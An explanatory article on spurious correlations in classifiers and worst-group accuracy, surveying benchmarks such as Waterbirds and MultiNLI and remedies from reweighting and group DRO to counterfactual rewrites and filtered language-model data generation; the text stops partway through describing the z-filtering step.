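# Generating training examples to break spurious correlations: methods, costs and effect on worst-group accuracy

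## Spurious correlations and worst-group accuracy

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new inputs, such as photographs or comments. In most collections of examples, some irrelevant feature tends to occur with the label. For instance, gulls and ducks mostly appear in front of water, so a classifier can distinguish them from woodland birds fairly well by the scenery alone, but it will then fail on a duck in a wood. Researchers call the link between scenery and label a *spurious correlation*, and a classifier's dependence on it a *shortcut*. One remedy is to add training examples in which the link does not hold, using a language model to generate text or an image generator to produce pictures. The value of this remedy depends on how ordinary training goes wrong and how many of the resulting errors cheaper methods can correct without new data.

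### Features, groups and two kinds of accuracy

A *core feature* carries the information that determines the label, such as a bird's bill, feet or plumage. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to it elsewhere. Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of sorting the same pictures by habitat, where the background would be the core feature and the bird the spurious one. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do live near water) from those introduced during data collection, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures.

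The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built from two existing collections for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background.

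A *group* is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land break the usual pairing, which makes them the *minority groups*. *ExMap* (2024) lists the counts:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 | 100% |
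| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 | 100% |

A rule that labels an image "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and "landbird" otherwise, gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%. It gets all 240 minority images wrong. In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so the same rule gets 2,255 + 642 = 2,897 of 5,794 images right, or 50%, the same as random guessing.

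Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, offer a way to measure how strong such a pairing is. They treat an input $x$ as a bundle of core features $x_{core}$ and an attribute $a$, here the background, and use Bayes' theorem to break the probability of a label $y$ into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{core} \mid y)}{P(x_{core})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{core})}{P(a \mid x_{core})} \cdot P(y)$$

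The factor that contains only the core features should be the same in training and test data. A spurious correlation makes the middle factor much larger than 1 in the training data, but this factor equals 1 in the test data. It is easy to calculate for Waterbirds if we ignore the core features. Water is the background in 95% of the training images of waterbirds but only 26% of all training images, a ratio of about 3.7. In the test set, both figures are 50%, so the ratio is 1.

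*Average accuracy* is the share of all examples that a classifier labels correctly. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy over all groups, which *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) writes as

$$\mathrm{WGA} = \min_{g} \mathrm{Acc}_g, \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_g = \frac{\text{correct predictions in group } g}{\text{examples in group } g}$$

The background-only rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero. Sagawa and colleagues, and others following them, calculate average test accuracy on Waterbirds by weighting each group by its share of the *training* set. This gives the background-only rule an average of 95% instead of 50%. A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way averaged 97%, about two points higher, and its worst-group accuracy was 60%.

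### Four other benchmarks

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the label is whether the person is blond and the spurious feature is gender. Of the four groups, only blond men are rare, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. A classifier that labels every man "not blond" is correct for about 98% of the men.

In the version of MetaShift that Yang and colleagues use, the task is to tell cats from dogs, with cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. The training set is small, with 2,276 images, and the rarest group has 196.

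MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Crowd workers produced the data, and negation words such as "never" and "nothing" ended up mostly in the contradictions. By the counts in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), 76% of the training pairs with a negation word are contradictions. The three labels, with and without a negation word, form six groups. The smallest is entailment with a negation word, which has 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs.

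CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. The spurious feature is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. One comment can mention several, so the groups overlap. In one version, with about 269,000 training comments, 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others. In the smaller version that Yang and colleagues use, with 148,304 comments, the smallest group has 1,003 comments.

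Much of the evidence on spurious correlations comes from these five datasets, although they have flaws. In Waterbirds, for example, three species of landbird were labelled as waterbirds until Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) corrected the labels in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*.

### Why standard training ends in the shortcut

Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a network until the average loss over the training set is as small as possible. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. With $n_g$ examples in group $g$ and $n$ in all, the average splits up by group:

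$$L(\theta) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n} L_g(\theta)$$

In Waterbirds, the share $n_g/n$ is 73% for landbirds on land and 1.2% for waterbirds on land. A network can therefore do badly on waterbirds on land with little effect on its average accuracy.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because a classifier that used only the bird would have a low loss in all four groups, and so a lower average than the background-only rule. Networks also rely on the background because they tend to learn simple features over complicated ones, even when both predict the label equally well, and a stretch of blue is a simpler pattern than a duck. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, and many others call this tendency simplicity bias. Noise may also make the background the better predictor within the training set, where the core features are harder to read than the background.

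*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) derives this preference for linear classifiers fitted to a network's features. Often many linear classifiers separate the training data perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then tends towards the one with the smallest weights that still keeps every example a fixed distance from the boundary. A feature that varies a lot can separate the classes with a small weight. In the paper's formula, relying on a direction $k$ by an amount $v_k$ carries a penalty of $v_k^2/\lambda_k$, where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data in that direction. If the spurious feature has 25 times the variance of the core feature, the same reliance carries one twenty-fifth of the penalty.

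A classifier that relies on a spurious feature can still fit the training examples that the feature gets wrong, in effect by memorising them, but this does not help it classify new examples. Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and every input also contains many coordinates of pure noise. The fitted classifier used the spurious feature to classify the majority and chance patterns in the noise to classify the remaining hundred or so. Large networks behave in much the same way. On Waterbirds, a network trained by Sagawa and colleagues had perfect accuracy on the training images of every group but got 60% of the worst group right on test images, so the training results did not reveal the problem.

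A network that relies on a spurious feature may still have learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no minority images, and its worst-group accuracy was 38%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, against 95.5% for a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The first network could recognise the birds, but its final layer gave the background too much weight. One limitation is that the network had already learned from a large general collection of photographs. Another is that much less of the core feature was recoverable in a harder artificial test, where the core feature was a picture of a car or a truck and a simple handwritten digit matched the label perfectly.

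### Remedies that add no data

*Reweighting* counts examples from rare groups more heavily in the loss. The usual weight is one divided by the group's share of the training set, so that each group contributes equally in total. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues get the same effect by picking a group at random, with equal chances, and drawing the next training example from it. Both methods require the background of every training image to be labelled. Just Train Twice, a 2021 method by Evan Liu and colleagues, avoids this by training a network once, collecting the examples it gets wrong, and training again with extra weight on those. The main weakness of reweighting is that a large network can memorise the training set. Once the loss on every training image is nearly zero, even a weight of 62 has little effect.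 Reweighting therefore needs a limit on how closely the network fits the training data, such as a strong penalty on large parameters or early stopping.

*Group DRO* (for distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest, $\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$. Sagawa and colleagues gave it a practical algorithm, which keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group, with the weights summing to one. At each step it draws an example from a random group, raises that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales all the weights, and then makes an ordinary training update multiplied by $q_g$. A large group can therefore gain weight if its loss is high, which cannot happen when groups are reweighted by size. The running time is within 5% of standard training. Group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set. Like reweighting,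 it also needs strong regularisation or early stopping, because fitting every training example perfectly minimises the worst group's loss as well as the average. An optional correction adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, with $C$ a constant to tune, because models generalise worse on small groups. This term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. Jo and colleagues object that a few dozen examples may not represent their group. In their altered Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test, so reweighting the training examples cannot show the model a seabird on land.

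*Last-layer retraining* replaces only the final layer of a trained classifier, a linear layer that computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features extracted by the earlier layers. In the best-known version, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), Kirichenko and colleagues train the network in the standard way, then discard the final layer and fit a new one by logistic regression on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. This takes minutes on a single graphics processor. On Waterbirds they have 2,048 features but only about 500 validation images, so they add a penalty that drives many of the weights to zero, and they average ten fits on different balanced subsets. DFR needs enough examples from the rarest groups to build the balanced set. The Waterbirds validation data contain 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training data, but most applications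 have no such reserve. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that a network sometimes discards an important attribute before the last layer, so refitting that layer can't recover it. Their version uses features from all the layers.

### Language models, diffusion models and fine-tuning

None of these methods can add to the 56 examples of waterbirds on land in the training set, but a *generator* (a generative model that produces new text or images for training) might be able to.

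The generator for text is a *language model*, a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible continuation and produces new text by repeatedly drawing one and appending it. The user steers the result with a prompt, the text the model has to continue. To produce the group that MultiNLI lacks, a prompt might ask for two sentences where the second follows from the first and contains the word "never".

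A *text-to-image diffusion model* usually generates the pictures. Developers train the model by adding random noise to captioned images and having it estimate the noise from the noisy image and its caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at every step by a written description, such as "a mallard in a bamboo forest" for Waterbirds.

*Fine-tuning* means taking a network already trained on a large general dataset and training it further on a smaller one for a particular task. Sagawa and colleagues produced the classifiers above this way, starting with ResNet-50, a pretrained image network, for the birds and faces, and with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, for MultiNLI, where three passes through the training pairs were enough. Generators can be fine-tuned too. A language model fine-tuned on MultiNLI will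 write pairs in the style of that dataset, with the same surplus of negation words in the contradictions unless someone removes it.

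## Balancing groups and writing counterfactuals without a generator

Before language models could write good training examples, researchers tried to break spurious correlations by copying rare examples, averaging existing ones, swapping words by rule and paying people to rewrite text. Most of these methods need very little computing, so a generator is worth using only if it does better.

### Three uses of new examples

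Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 film reviews, 500 of horror films and 500 of romances. If 400 of the horror reviews are negative and 400 of the romance reviews are positive, genre predicts the label, even though a horror film can be good. In the negative review "A horror film with a dull script", the genre is the spurious feature and "dull" is the core feature.

*Balancing* adds examples to the rare groups until genre and label are independent. This collection needs 300 more positive horror reviews, such as "The best horror film in years", and 300 more negative reviews of romances. The review of the dull script stays as it is. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define the balanced distribution $Q$ by rescaling the training distribution $P$, where $X$ is the input, $Y$ the label and $Z$ the spurious feature:

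$$Q(X,Y,Z) = P(X,Y,Z)\,\frac{P(Y)\,P(Z)}{P(Y,Z)}$$

The factor is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 2.5 for positive horror reviews and 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.625 for negative ones. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by its factor, while adding examples changes the group sizes.

A *label-keeping edit* pairs an example with a copy that has a different spurious feature but the same label. If the edit changes a review's genre to produce "A romance with a dull script", the review is still negative, so the pair is evidence that genre doesn't affect the label.

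A *label-flipping edit* changes the core feature and, with it, the label. The edited review "A horror film with a brilliant script" is positive only because of the word "brilliant". Both kinds of edit produce a *counterfactual example*, a version of an example with one chosen feature changed and the rest kept.

Editing all 1,000 reviews in either way would also balance the collection. Swapping the genres turns the 400 negative horror reviews into 400 negative romance reviews, which join the 100 already there, and all four groups end up with 500. Editing also produces pairs that differ in only one respect, which balancing alone does not. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes making a feature uninformative about the label, which balancing does, from making a model invariant to the feature, so that its prediction stays the same when only that feature changes. Label-keeping edits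 are meant to produce invariance directly.

Another advantage of label-flipping edits is that nobody has to name the spurious feature. Any word the editor leaves alone ends up equally common under both labels, including words nobody suspected. However, the editor has to know what determines the label.

### Hard cases

Balancing cannot help if a group has no examples. With no negative reviews of romances, the formula above divides by zero, and there is nothing to copy. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) reports results on CivilComments with one group removed from the training set. In one case, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 38.0% and group DRO 43.7%. Mixup, a method that blends random pairs of training examples, did slightly worse than standard training in two other cases (58.7% against 61.3%, and 62.3% against 64.3%). The paper's own training method, which adds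 no data, reached 67.0% and 71.0% in those two cases. Either kind of edit would fill the gap, since changing the genre of a negative horror review or the sentiment of a positive romance review produces a negative romance review.

A feature can also be partly causal. Negation words are the spurious feature in MultiNLI, yet "not" really does change what a sentence means. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe such features with two probabilities:

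- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an example would lose its label if something else replaced the feature.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that putting the feature into an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

A director's name, such as "Spielberg", has low necessity and low sufficiency for the label "positive". The word "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency for "contradiction", because the label often depends on the word but the word alone does not determine the label.

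Label-keeping edits don't work for a feature like "not", because deleting it from "not a good film" turns a negative review into a positive one. Balancing is possible but harder to justify, since "not" and the label would be related even in a perfectly collected dataset. Joshi and colleagues found that balancing did not make accuracy equal across values of such a feature. A label-flipping edit that keeps "not" has to change other words, as in "not a bad film", and the classifier then has to learn how "not" combines with them.

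The choice of those other words matters a great deal. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, on MultiNLI and tested it on sentence pairs that share most of their words but in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy was 93.6% on such pairs from MultiNLI but 56.2% on those from HANS, a test set with constructions that are rare in MultiNLI. Part of the difference probably comes from the unfamiliar constructions rather than the word overlap that the test was meant to isolate.

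In the remaining hard case, changing one feature always changes the other. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of a bear's fur, whose colour depends on both the animal and its surroundings. Film reviews have the same problem. "It scared me half to death" is praise for a horror film but a complaint about a cartoon for toddlers, so changing the genre also changes the label. A careful human editor would notice this, but a rule that swaps genre words would keep the old label.

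Balancing does not solve this problem either. Schrouff and colleagues trained networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, with a strip of red or blue noise at the top of each picture. When the colour was simply correlated with the label, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% with standard training to 83.6%. They then made the colour depend on both the label and the other factor through a logical OR, so that one colour appeared only when both were zero. Even in the balanced data, that colour always occurred with the same label. On test images without this link, worst-group accuracy was 0%.

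In another version, they balanced the colour but left a second spurious feature, a green cross in one of the top corners, correlated with the label. Worst-group accuracy was then 55.5%, because balancing on one feature does not correct for others that nobody has identified.

### Copying and interpolating

The quickest way to balance a dataset is to discard examples from the common groups. *When More is Less* (2023) tested this on medical data from more than one hospital, where the hospital was the spurious feature. Balancing hospital and label improved the classifier in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a second source of data had made it worse. But it made the classifier worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the extra data had helped, probably because balancing discarded data.

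Copying the rare examples avoids that loss. In Waterbirds, including each waterbird on land 62 times has much the same effect as reweighting it by 62. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) showed in *SMOTE* why copies add so little, using a mammography dataset with 260 calcifications among 11,183 samples. Decision trees trained on many copies formed a small separate region around each copied point. The trees became larger, and they detected fewer new calcifications than trees trained on the synthetic examples the paper proposed.

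Those synthetic examples come from interpolation. SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique) describes each example by a list of numbers, takes a rare example $x_i$, picks one of its five nearest neighbours $x_j$ from the same class at random, and places a new example somewhere on the line between them:

$$x_{new} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad \lambda \sim U(0,1)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the example (6, 4) and its neighbour (4, 3) produce the new example (5, 3.5). The method was designed for rare classes, but it can also be used within a rare group.

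The evidence for SMOTE looks weaker than it did at first. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen et al., 2026) audited 76 papers and ran its own benchmark on tabular data. SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of the benchmark comparisons when performance was measured by the geometric mean of the accuracies on the two classes, but in only 49.7% when it was measured by ROC-AUC, which reflects how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones. With strong classifiers, weighting the classes did just as well as SMOTE. Adjusting the threshold for a positive prediction did better than SMOTE on the geometric mean. SMOTE mostly moved the dividing line between the classes, which doesn't require new data.

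This result only partly carries over to spurious correlations. A lower threshold for "waterbird" would catch more waterbirds on land but mislabel more landbirds on water, so no single threshold can fix the errors in both minority groups. Intharah and colleagues also limit their conclusions to tabular data, and half of the datasets whose size they could read had nine features or fewer.

Interpolation has a more basic weakness with images and text, because averaging two photographs of ducks produces a double exposure, and two words have no midpoint. Interpolation can work on a network's internal features instead, but each new point still lies between two known ones, so, like reweighting, it cannot supply a kind of bird that the group lacks.

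### Mixing chosen pairs

LISA, a method that Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, introduced, also blends examples, but it chooses the pairs so that they work against the spurious correlation. It builds on mixup, which blends the labels in the same proportion as the inputs:

$$x_{mix} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad y_{mix} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

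LISA blends pairs of examples that either share a label and differ in the spurious feature, or share the spurious feature and differ in label. Blending a waterbird on water with a waterbird on land mixes the backgrounds but keeps the label "waterbird", much like a label-keeping edit. Blending a waterbird and a landbird that are both on water keeps the water background while the label changes with the bird, much like a label-flipping edit. A setting determines how often each kind of pair is used. Yao and colleagues used the two equally often for Waterbirds and CelebA, and only same-label pairs for CivilComments. For text, a method of this kind can blend the internal features that BERT computes.

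The worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs, were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
| Reweighting | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 87.2% | 70.0% |
| Mixup with random pairs | 56.2% | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| Mixup with random pairs, plus reweighting | 85.6% | 88.0% | 66.1% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

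Mixup with random pairs lowered worst-group accuracy on both image datasets, so the choice of pairs matters. Reweighting alone accounts for most of the improvement over standard training, and LISA added between one and six points beyond that. Some of LISA's gain may also come from balancing. When LISA pairs each of the 1,057 waterbirds on water with a waterbird on land, only 56 are available, so each of them is used about 19 times.

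Yao and colleagues also proved that LISA has a lower worst-group error than standard training or ordinary mixup in a simplified model with normally distributed features and a strong spurious correlation. The theorem requires the smallest group to have many more examples than there are features. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 examples, and ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features, so the theorem does not cover the dataset on which LISA looks useful.

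LISA needs group labels for the whole training set and at least a few examples of every group. If the dataset has no waterbirds on land, LISA cannot produce them, because neither rule allows blending a waterbird on water with a landbird on land.

### Paying people to rewrite text

Unlike interpolation, a person can change what a text means and leave everything else alone. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) took 2,500 film reviews from the IMDb collection, half positive and half negative, after leaving out the longest fifth. They gave each review to two crowd workers, with instructions to reverse its sentiment, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every rewrite over four weeks, rejected about 2% and kept one per review, which gave 1,707 pairs for training.

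Workers also revised 2,500 sentence pairs from SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind as MultiNLI. They rewrote either sentence to fit each of the two other labels, and three other workers checked each result. This produced 6,664 new training pairs.

In all, 713 people took part, and the work cost about \$10,800. In pilot runs, rewriting a review took around five minutes, so rewriting each of the 2,500 reviews twice would take about 400 hours.

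The rewriters found varied ways to reverse a review's sentiment. To make a positive review negative, one changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", and another put "realistic" in quotation marks and added "who are they kidding?". Others changed the star rating. When two people rewrote the same review, the places they edited overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% for the longest reviews. A review evidently contains many core features, and a single rewrite changes only some of them.

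Kaushik and colleagues then compared classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews with classifiers trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 rewrites. The accuracy of a support vector machine, here a linear classifier of word counts, rose from 54.3% to 87.3% on rewritten test reviews and fell from 85.1% to 83.7% on original ones. Words such as "horror" and "romantic", which had been among its strongest predictors, no longer predicted sentiment. BERT gained less on the rewritten reviews, rising from 86.1% to 95.1%, because it had relied less on such words.

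Those gains partly reflect familiarity with that kind of text, because workers from the same pool wrote the rewritten training and test reviews under the same instructions. On text from other sources, which is a fairer test, BERT's average accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% for Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% for Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% for Yelp reviews. The paper does not report worst-group accuracy.

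### Swapping words for their opposites

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, tried to automate the rewriting with a dictionary. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a logistic regression on which words each text contains, and list the words with large weights. In a set of Amazon book reviews, these included both "boring" and "free", since readers often complained about free books.
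2. For each listed word, look for a text with the opposite label that is nearly identical once the key word is removed from both. "This was an amazing book" matches "This was a boring book". If the best match has a similarity of more than 0.95, as measured by BERT, treat the word as a core feature.
3. Look up antonyms, and keep those whose weight in the classifier has the opposite sign.
4. Replace every core word in a text with an antonym and flip the label. "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" becomes a positive review of a free book that sounded interesting.
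5. Train a new classifier on the original and edited texts together.

The matching step found 32 core words in the film reviews, and human annotators agreed with 27 of them. On the book reviews, the weight of "free" shrank from −1.41 to −0.92, so the classifier still relied on it, but less.

Wang and Culotta tested the method on the film reviews and human rewrites of Kaushik and colleagues, again with logistic regression:

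| Examples added to the training set | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on human rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 61.5% |
| Antonym swaps, core words found automatically | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Antonym swaps, 282 core words chosen by people | 77.3% | 85.7% |
| Human rewrites | 81.8% | 86.9% |

When human annotators supplied the list of core words, the dictionary method came within about a point of human rewriting. About 100 words gave most of the gain, and choosing them takes much less work than rewriting 1,700 reviews.

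The antonym swaps lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews. Wang and Culotta attribute this to giving up correlations that still hold in the original test data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because human rewrites broke the same correlations without any loss. Clumsy swaps probably contributed too. A dictionary has no antonym for sarcastic quotation marks, and swapping antonyms turns "The whole movie consists of terrible dialogue" into "The whole movie consists of pleasant dialogue," which few reviewers would write. The method also doesn't suit many other tasks, because classes such as ducks or sports reports have no antonyms.

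### When the edits cover only some core features

Even human rewrites can make a classifier worse. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of a picture of two children eating pizza. The sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from the picture's description, and changing "eating" to "drinking" makes it a contradiction. Every other word in this pair appears once with each label, so a simple classifier learns to rely only on the verb. It stops giving weight to any spurious words, but also to "two", so it misses the contradiction if someone changes "two" to "three".

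They make the argument precise with a linear model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The core features $x_r$ and the spurious features $x_s$ are lists of numbers that both vary around a mean that depends on the label:

$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r, I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, I)$$

A least-squares classifier fitted to ordinary data uses both the core features and the spurious feature $x_s$, since both predict $y$. A full label-flipping edit shifts the core features by $-2y\mu_r$, to values typical of the opposite class, without changing $x_s$. In the original and edited examples together, every value of $x_s$ occurs with both labels, so a classifier fitted to them gives $x_s$ zero weight.

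Now suppose the edit changes only some of the core features, $x_{r1}$, and leaves the others, $x_{r2}$, unchanged. Every value of $x_{r2}$ then also occurs with both labels, so the classifier gives these features a weight of zero too, even though they carry information about the label.

Whether the edits are still worth making depends on how much of the core signal they cover. Let $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ both have length 1, and let $a = \lVert \mu_{r1} \rVert^2$ be the share of the core signal in the edited features. The error is the average squared difference from the predictions of a classifier that uses all the core features and nothing else, on test data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label. For a classifier fitted to ordinary data it is 1/6. With partial edits it is

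$$\ell_{partial} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

which is more than 1/6 whenever $a$ is below one half. Joshi and He put the threshold at about 0.77, but their derivation leaves out the covariance between the edited and unedited core features, and including it gives one half. In this model, then, edits that cover less than half of the core signal do more harm than good.

To see whether real classifiers behave this way, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI rewrites by type of edit, such as inserting a phrase, replacing a word or changing a negation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. Training on insertions raised accuracy on new insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it on word replacements from 75.2% to 67.8% and on negation changes from 69.3% to 55.0%.

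On a set of yes-or-no questions, however, training on replaced words improved accuracy on every other type of edit. When the SNLI edits made up only a tenth of 7,000 training examples, the harm mostly disappeared, presumably because the classifier could still learn the other core features from the ordinary examples.

Joshi and He compared the SNLI rewrites with a more practical alternative, collecting more ordinary data. They trained on sets of different sizes and tested on MultiNLI. The rewrites helped only below about 2,000 examples, and beyond that the same number of ordinary examples did better. Stronger pretraining also removed the benefit. BERT scored 60.2% with rewrites and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with them and 73.8% without. Both models are old, but if the pattern holds, today's classifiers have even less to gain from a narrow set of edits.

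The rewrites also strengthened the spurious correlation between negation words and contradiction, which they should have weakened. Workers often added "not", an easy way to turn a sentence into a contradiction, so contradictions became even more common among sentences with a negation word. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% with ordinary data to 55.7% with rewrites. These pairs are the minority groups in the usual MultiNLI benchmark.

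When Joshi and He kept the number of examples fixed and added more types of edit, accuracy on MultiNLI rose. The variety of edits therefore matters as well as their number, and both are hard to get by hand or from a dictionary. Joshi and He suggested having a generative model write varied edits and paying people only to label them. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argued in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits by people or programs are too simple, and had a language model make larger changes to film reviews. In some settings, training on the model's reviews gave better results than training on the human rewrites.

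## Fine-tuned text generators with a filter

A language model can write millions of training examples, far more than crowd workers could rewrite by hand, but a model fine-tuned on a biased dataset tends to write biased examples. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) describes the first complete pipeline that addresses this problem for natural language inference, the task in SNLI and MultiNLI. Each example in this task is a pair of sentences, a *premise* followed by a *hypothesis*. The pipeline has a generator and two filters, one for wrong labels and one for spurious correlations.

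### Writing pairs that fit their labels

The generator is GPT-2 large, a language model from 2019. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on SNLI and another on MultiNLI, with each pair in the order premise, label, hypothesis. The model therefore learns the probability of a pair in three parts:

$$p(P, l, H) = p(P)\; p(l \mid P)\; p(H \mid l, P)$$

The generator produces a premise $P$, then a label $l$, and then a hypothesis $H$ to match. Two other orders worked less well in early trials.

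After ordinary fine-tuning, the hypothesis often did not fit the label. Wu and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss, which uses each training pair with a wrong label $l'$ in place of the right one:

$$L_{consistency} = -\sum_{t} \log\bigl(1 - p(H_t \mid l', P, H_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here $H_t$ is the word (or piece of a word) at position $t$, and $H_{<t}$ is everything before it. Suppose the premise is about a man playing a guitar and the hypothesis is "A man is making music", but the label has been changed to "contradiction". If the model gives "music" a probability of 0.9, that word adds 2.3 to the loss, while a probability of 0.1 adds 0.1. This technique, called unlikelihood training, teaches the model to make the hypothesis depend on the label.

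Many bad pairs remained, so a RoBERTa-large classifier trained on the original dataset checked each one. A pair stayed only if the classifier gave its label a probability above 95%. About 2 million of the 5 million pairs from the final SNLI generator passed. The rejected pairs were mostly ungrammatical or mislabelled. However, because the classifier learned from biased data, it may be least certain about pairs that go against a shortcut, so the filter risks removing the most useful ones.

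### Measuring how well a feature predicts the label

For the second filter, Wu and colleagues took their measure of spurious correlation from *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021). *Competency Problems* makes the strict assumption that no single word should predict the label in a language task. "Amazing" can appear in a sarcastic review or after "not", so the label should depend on how the words combine. By this standard, even "dull" in a negative film review is a spurious feature.

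Gardner and colleagues also show why collecting more data does not help. In a task with two labels, an annotator might think of examples at random but discard an example with probability $r$ whenever a certain word appears with the less expected label. The expected label then makes up $1/(2-r)$ of the remaining examples with that word. With $r = 0.5$, this share is two thirds, however many examples the annotator writes. A generator fine-tuned on these examples has the same bias.

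To detect such a bias, they compare the observed share of a label with the share expected by chance. For a feature $x$ that occurs in $n$ examples, of which a share $\hat{p}(l \mid x)$ have label $l$, the z-statistic is

$$z(x, l) = \frac{\hat{p}(l \mid x) - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

With three labels, $p_0$ is 1/3. If "sleeping" occurs in 100 hypotheses and 60 of them are contradictions, the numerator is 0.60 − 0.333 = 0.267, the denominator is 0.047, and $z$ is about 5.7. A word that occurs in 10,000 hypotheses gets the same score if only 36% of them are contradictions.

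The measure therefore also catches slight imbalances in very common words. In SNLI, the two words most strongly linked to the neutral label were "for" and "to". Classifiers learn such links. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a classifier trained on SNLI and compared the 50 highest-scoring words for each label with the 50 lowest-scoring. The high-scoring words raised the predicted probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points. One-word inputs are unnatural, though, so the effect within a sentence may differ.

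### Filtering batch by batch

Wu and colleagues computed $z$ for a list of features that should not determine the label:

- every word and every pair of adjacent words, counted separately for premises and hypotheses
- the length of the hypothesis, and its length relative to the premise
- the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise
- the prediction of a BERT classifier that sees only the hypothesis

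The last feature covers more than the others because it also captures spurious features that nobody has named. Judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise requires reading the premise, so a classifier that judges correctly from the hypothesis alone must be using spurious features.

The filter, which they call z-filtering, works as follows:

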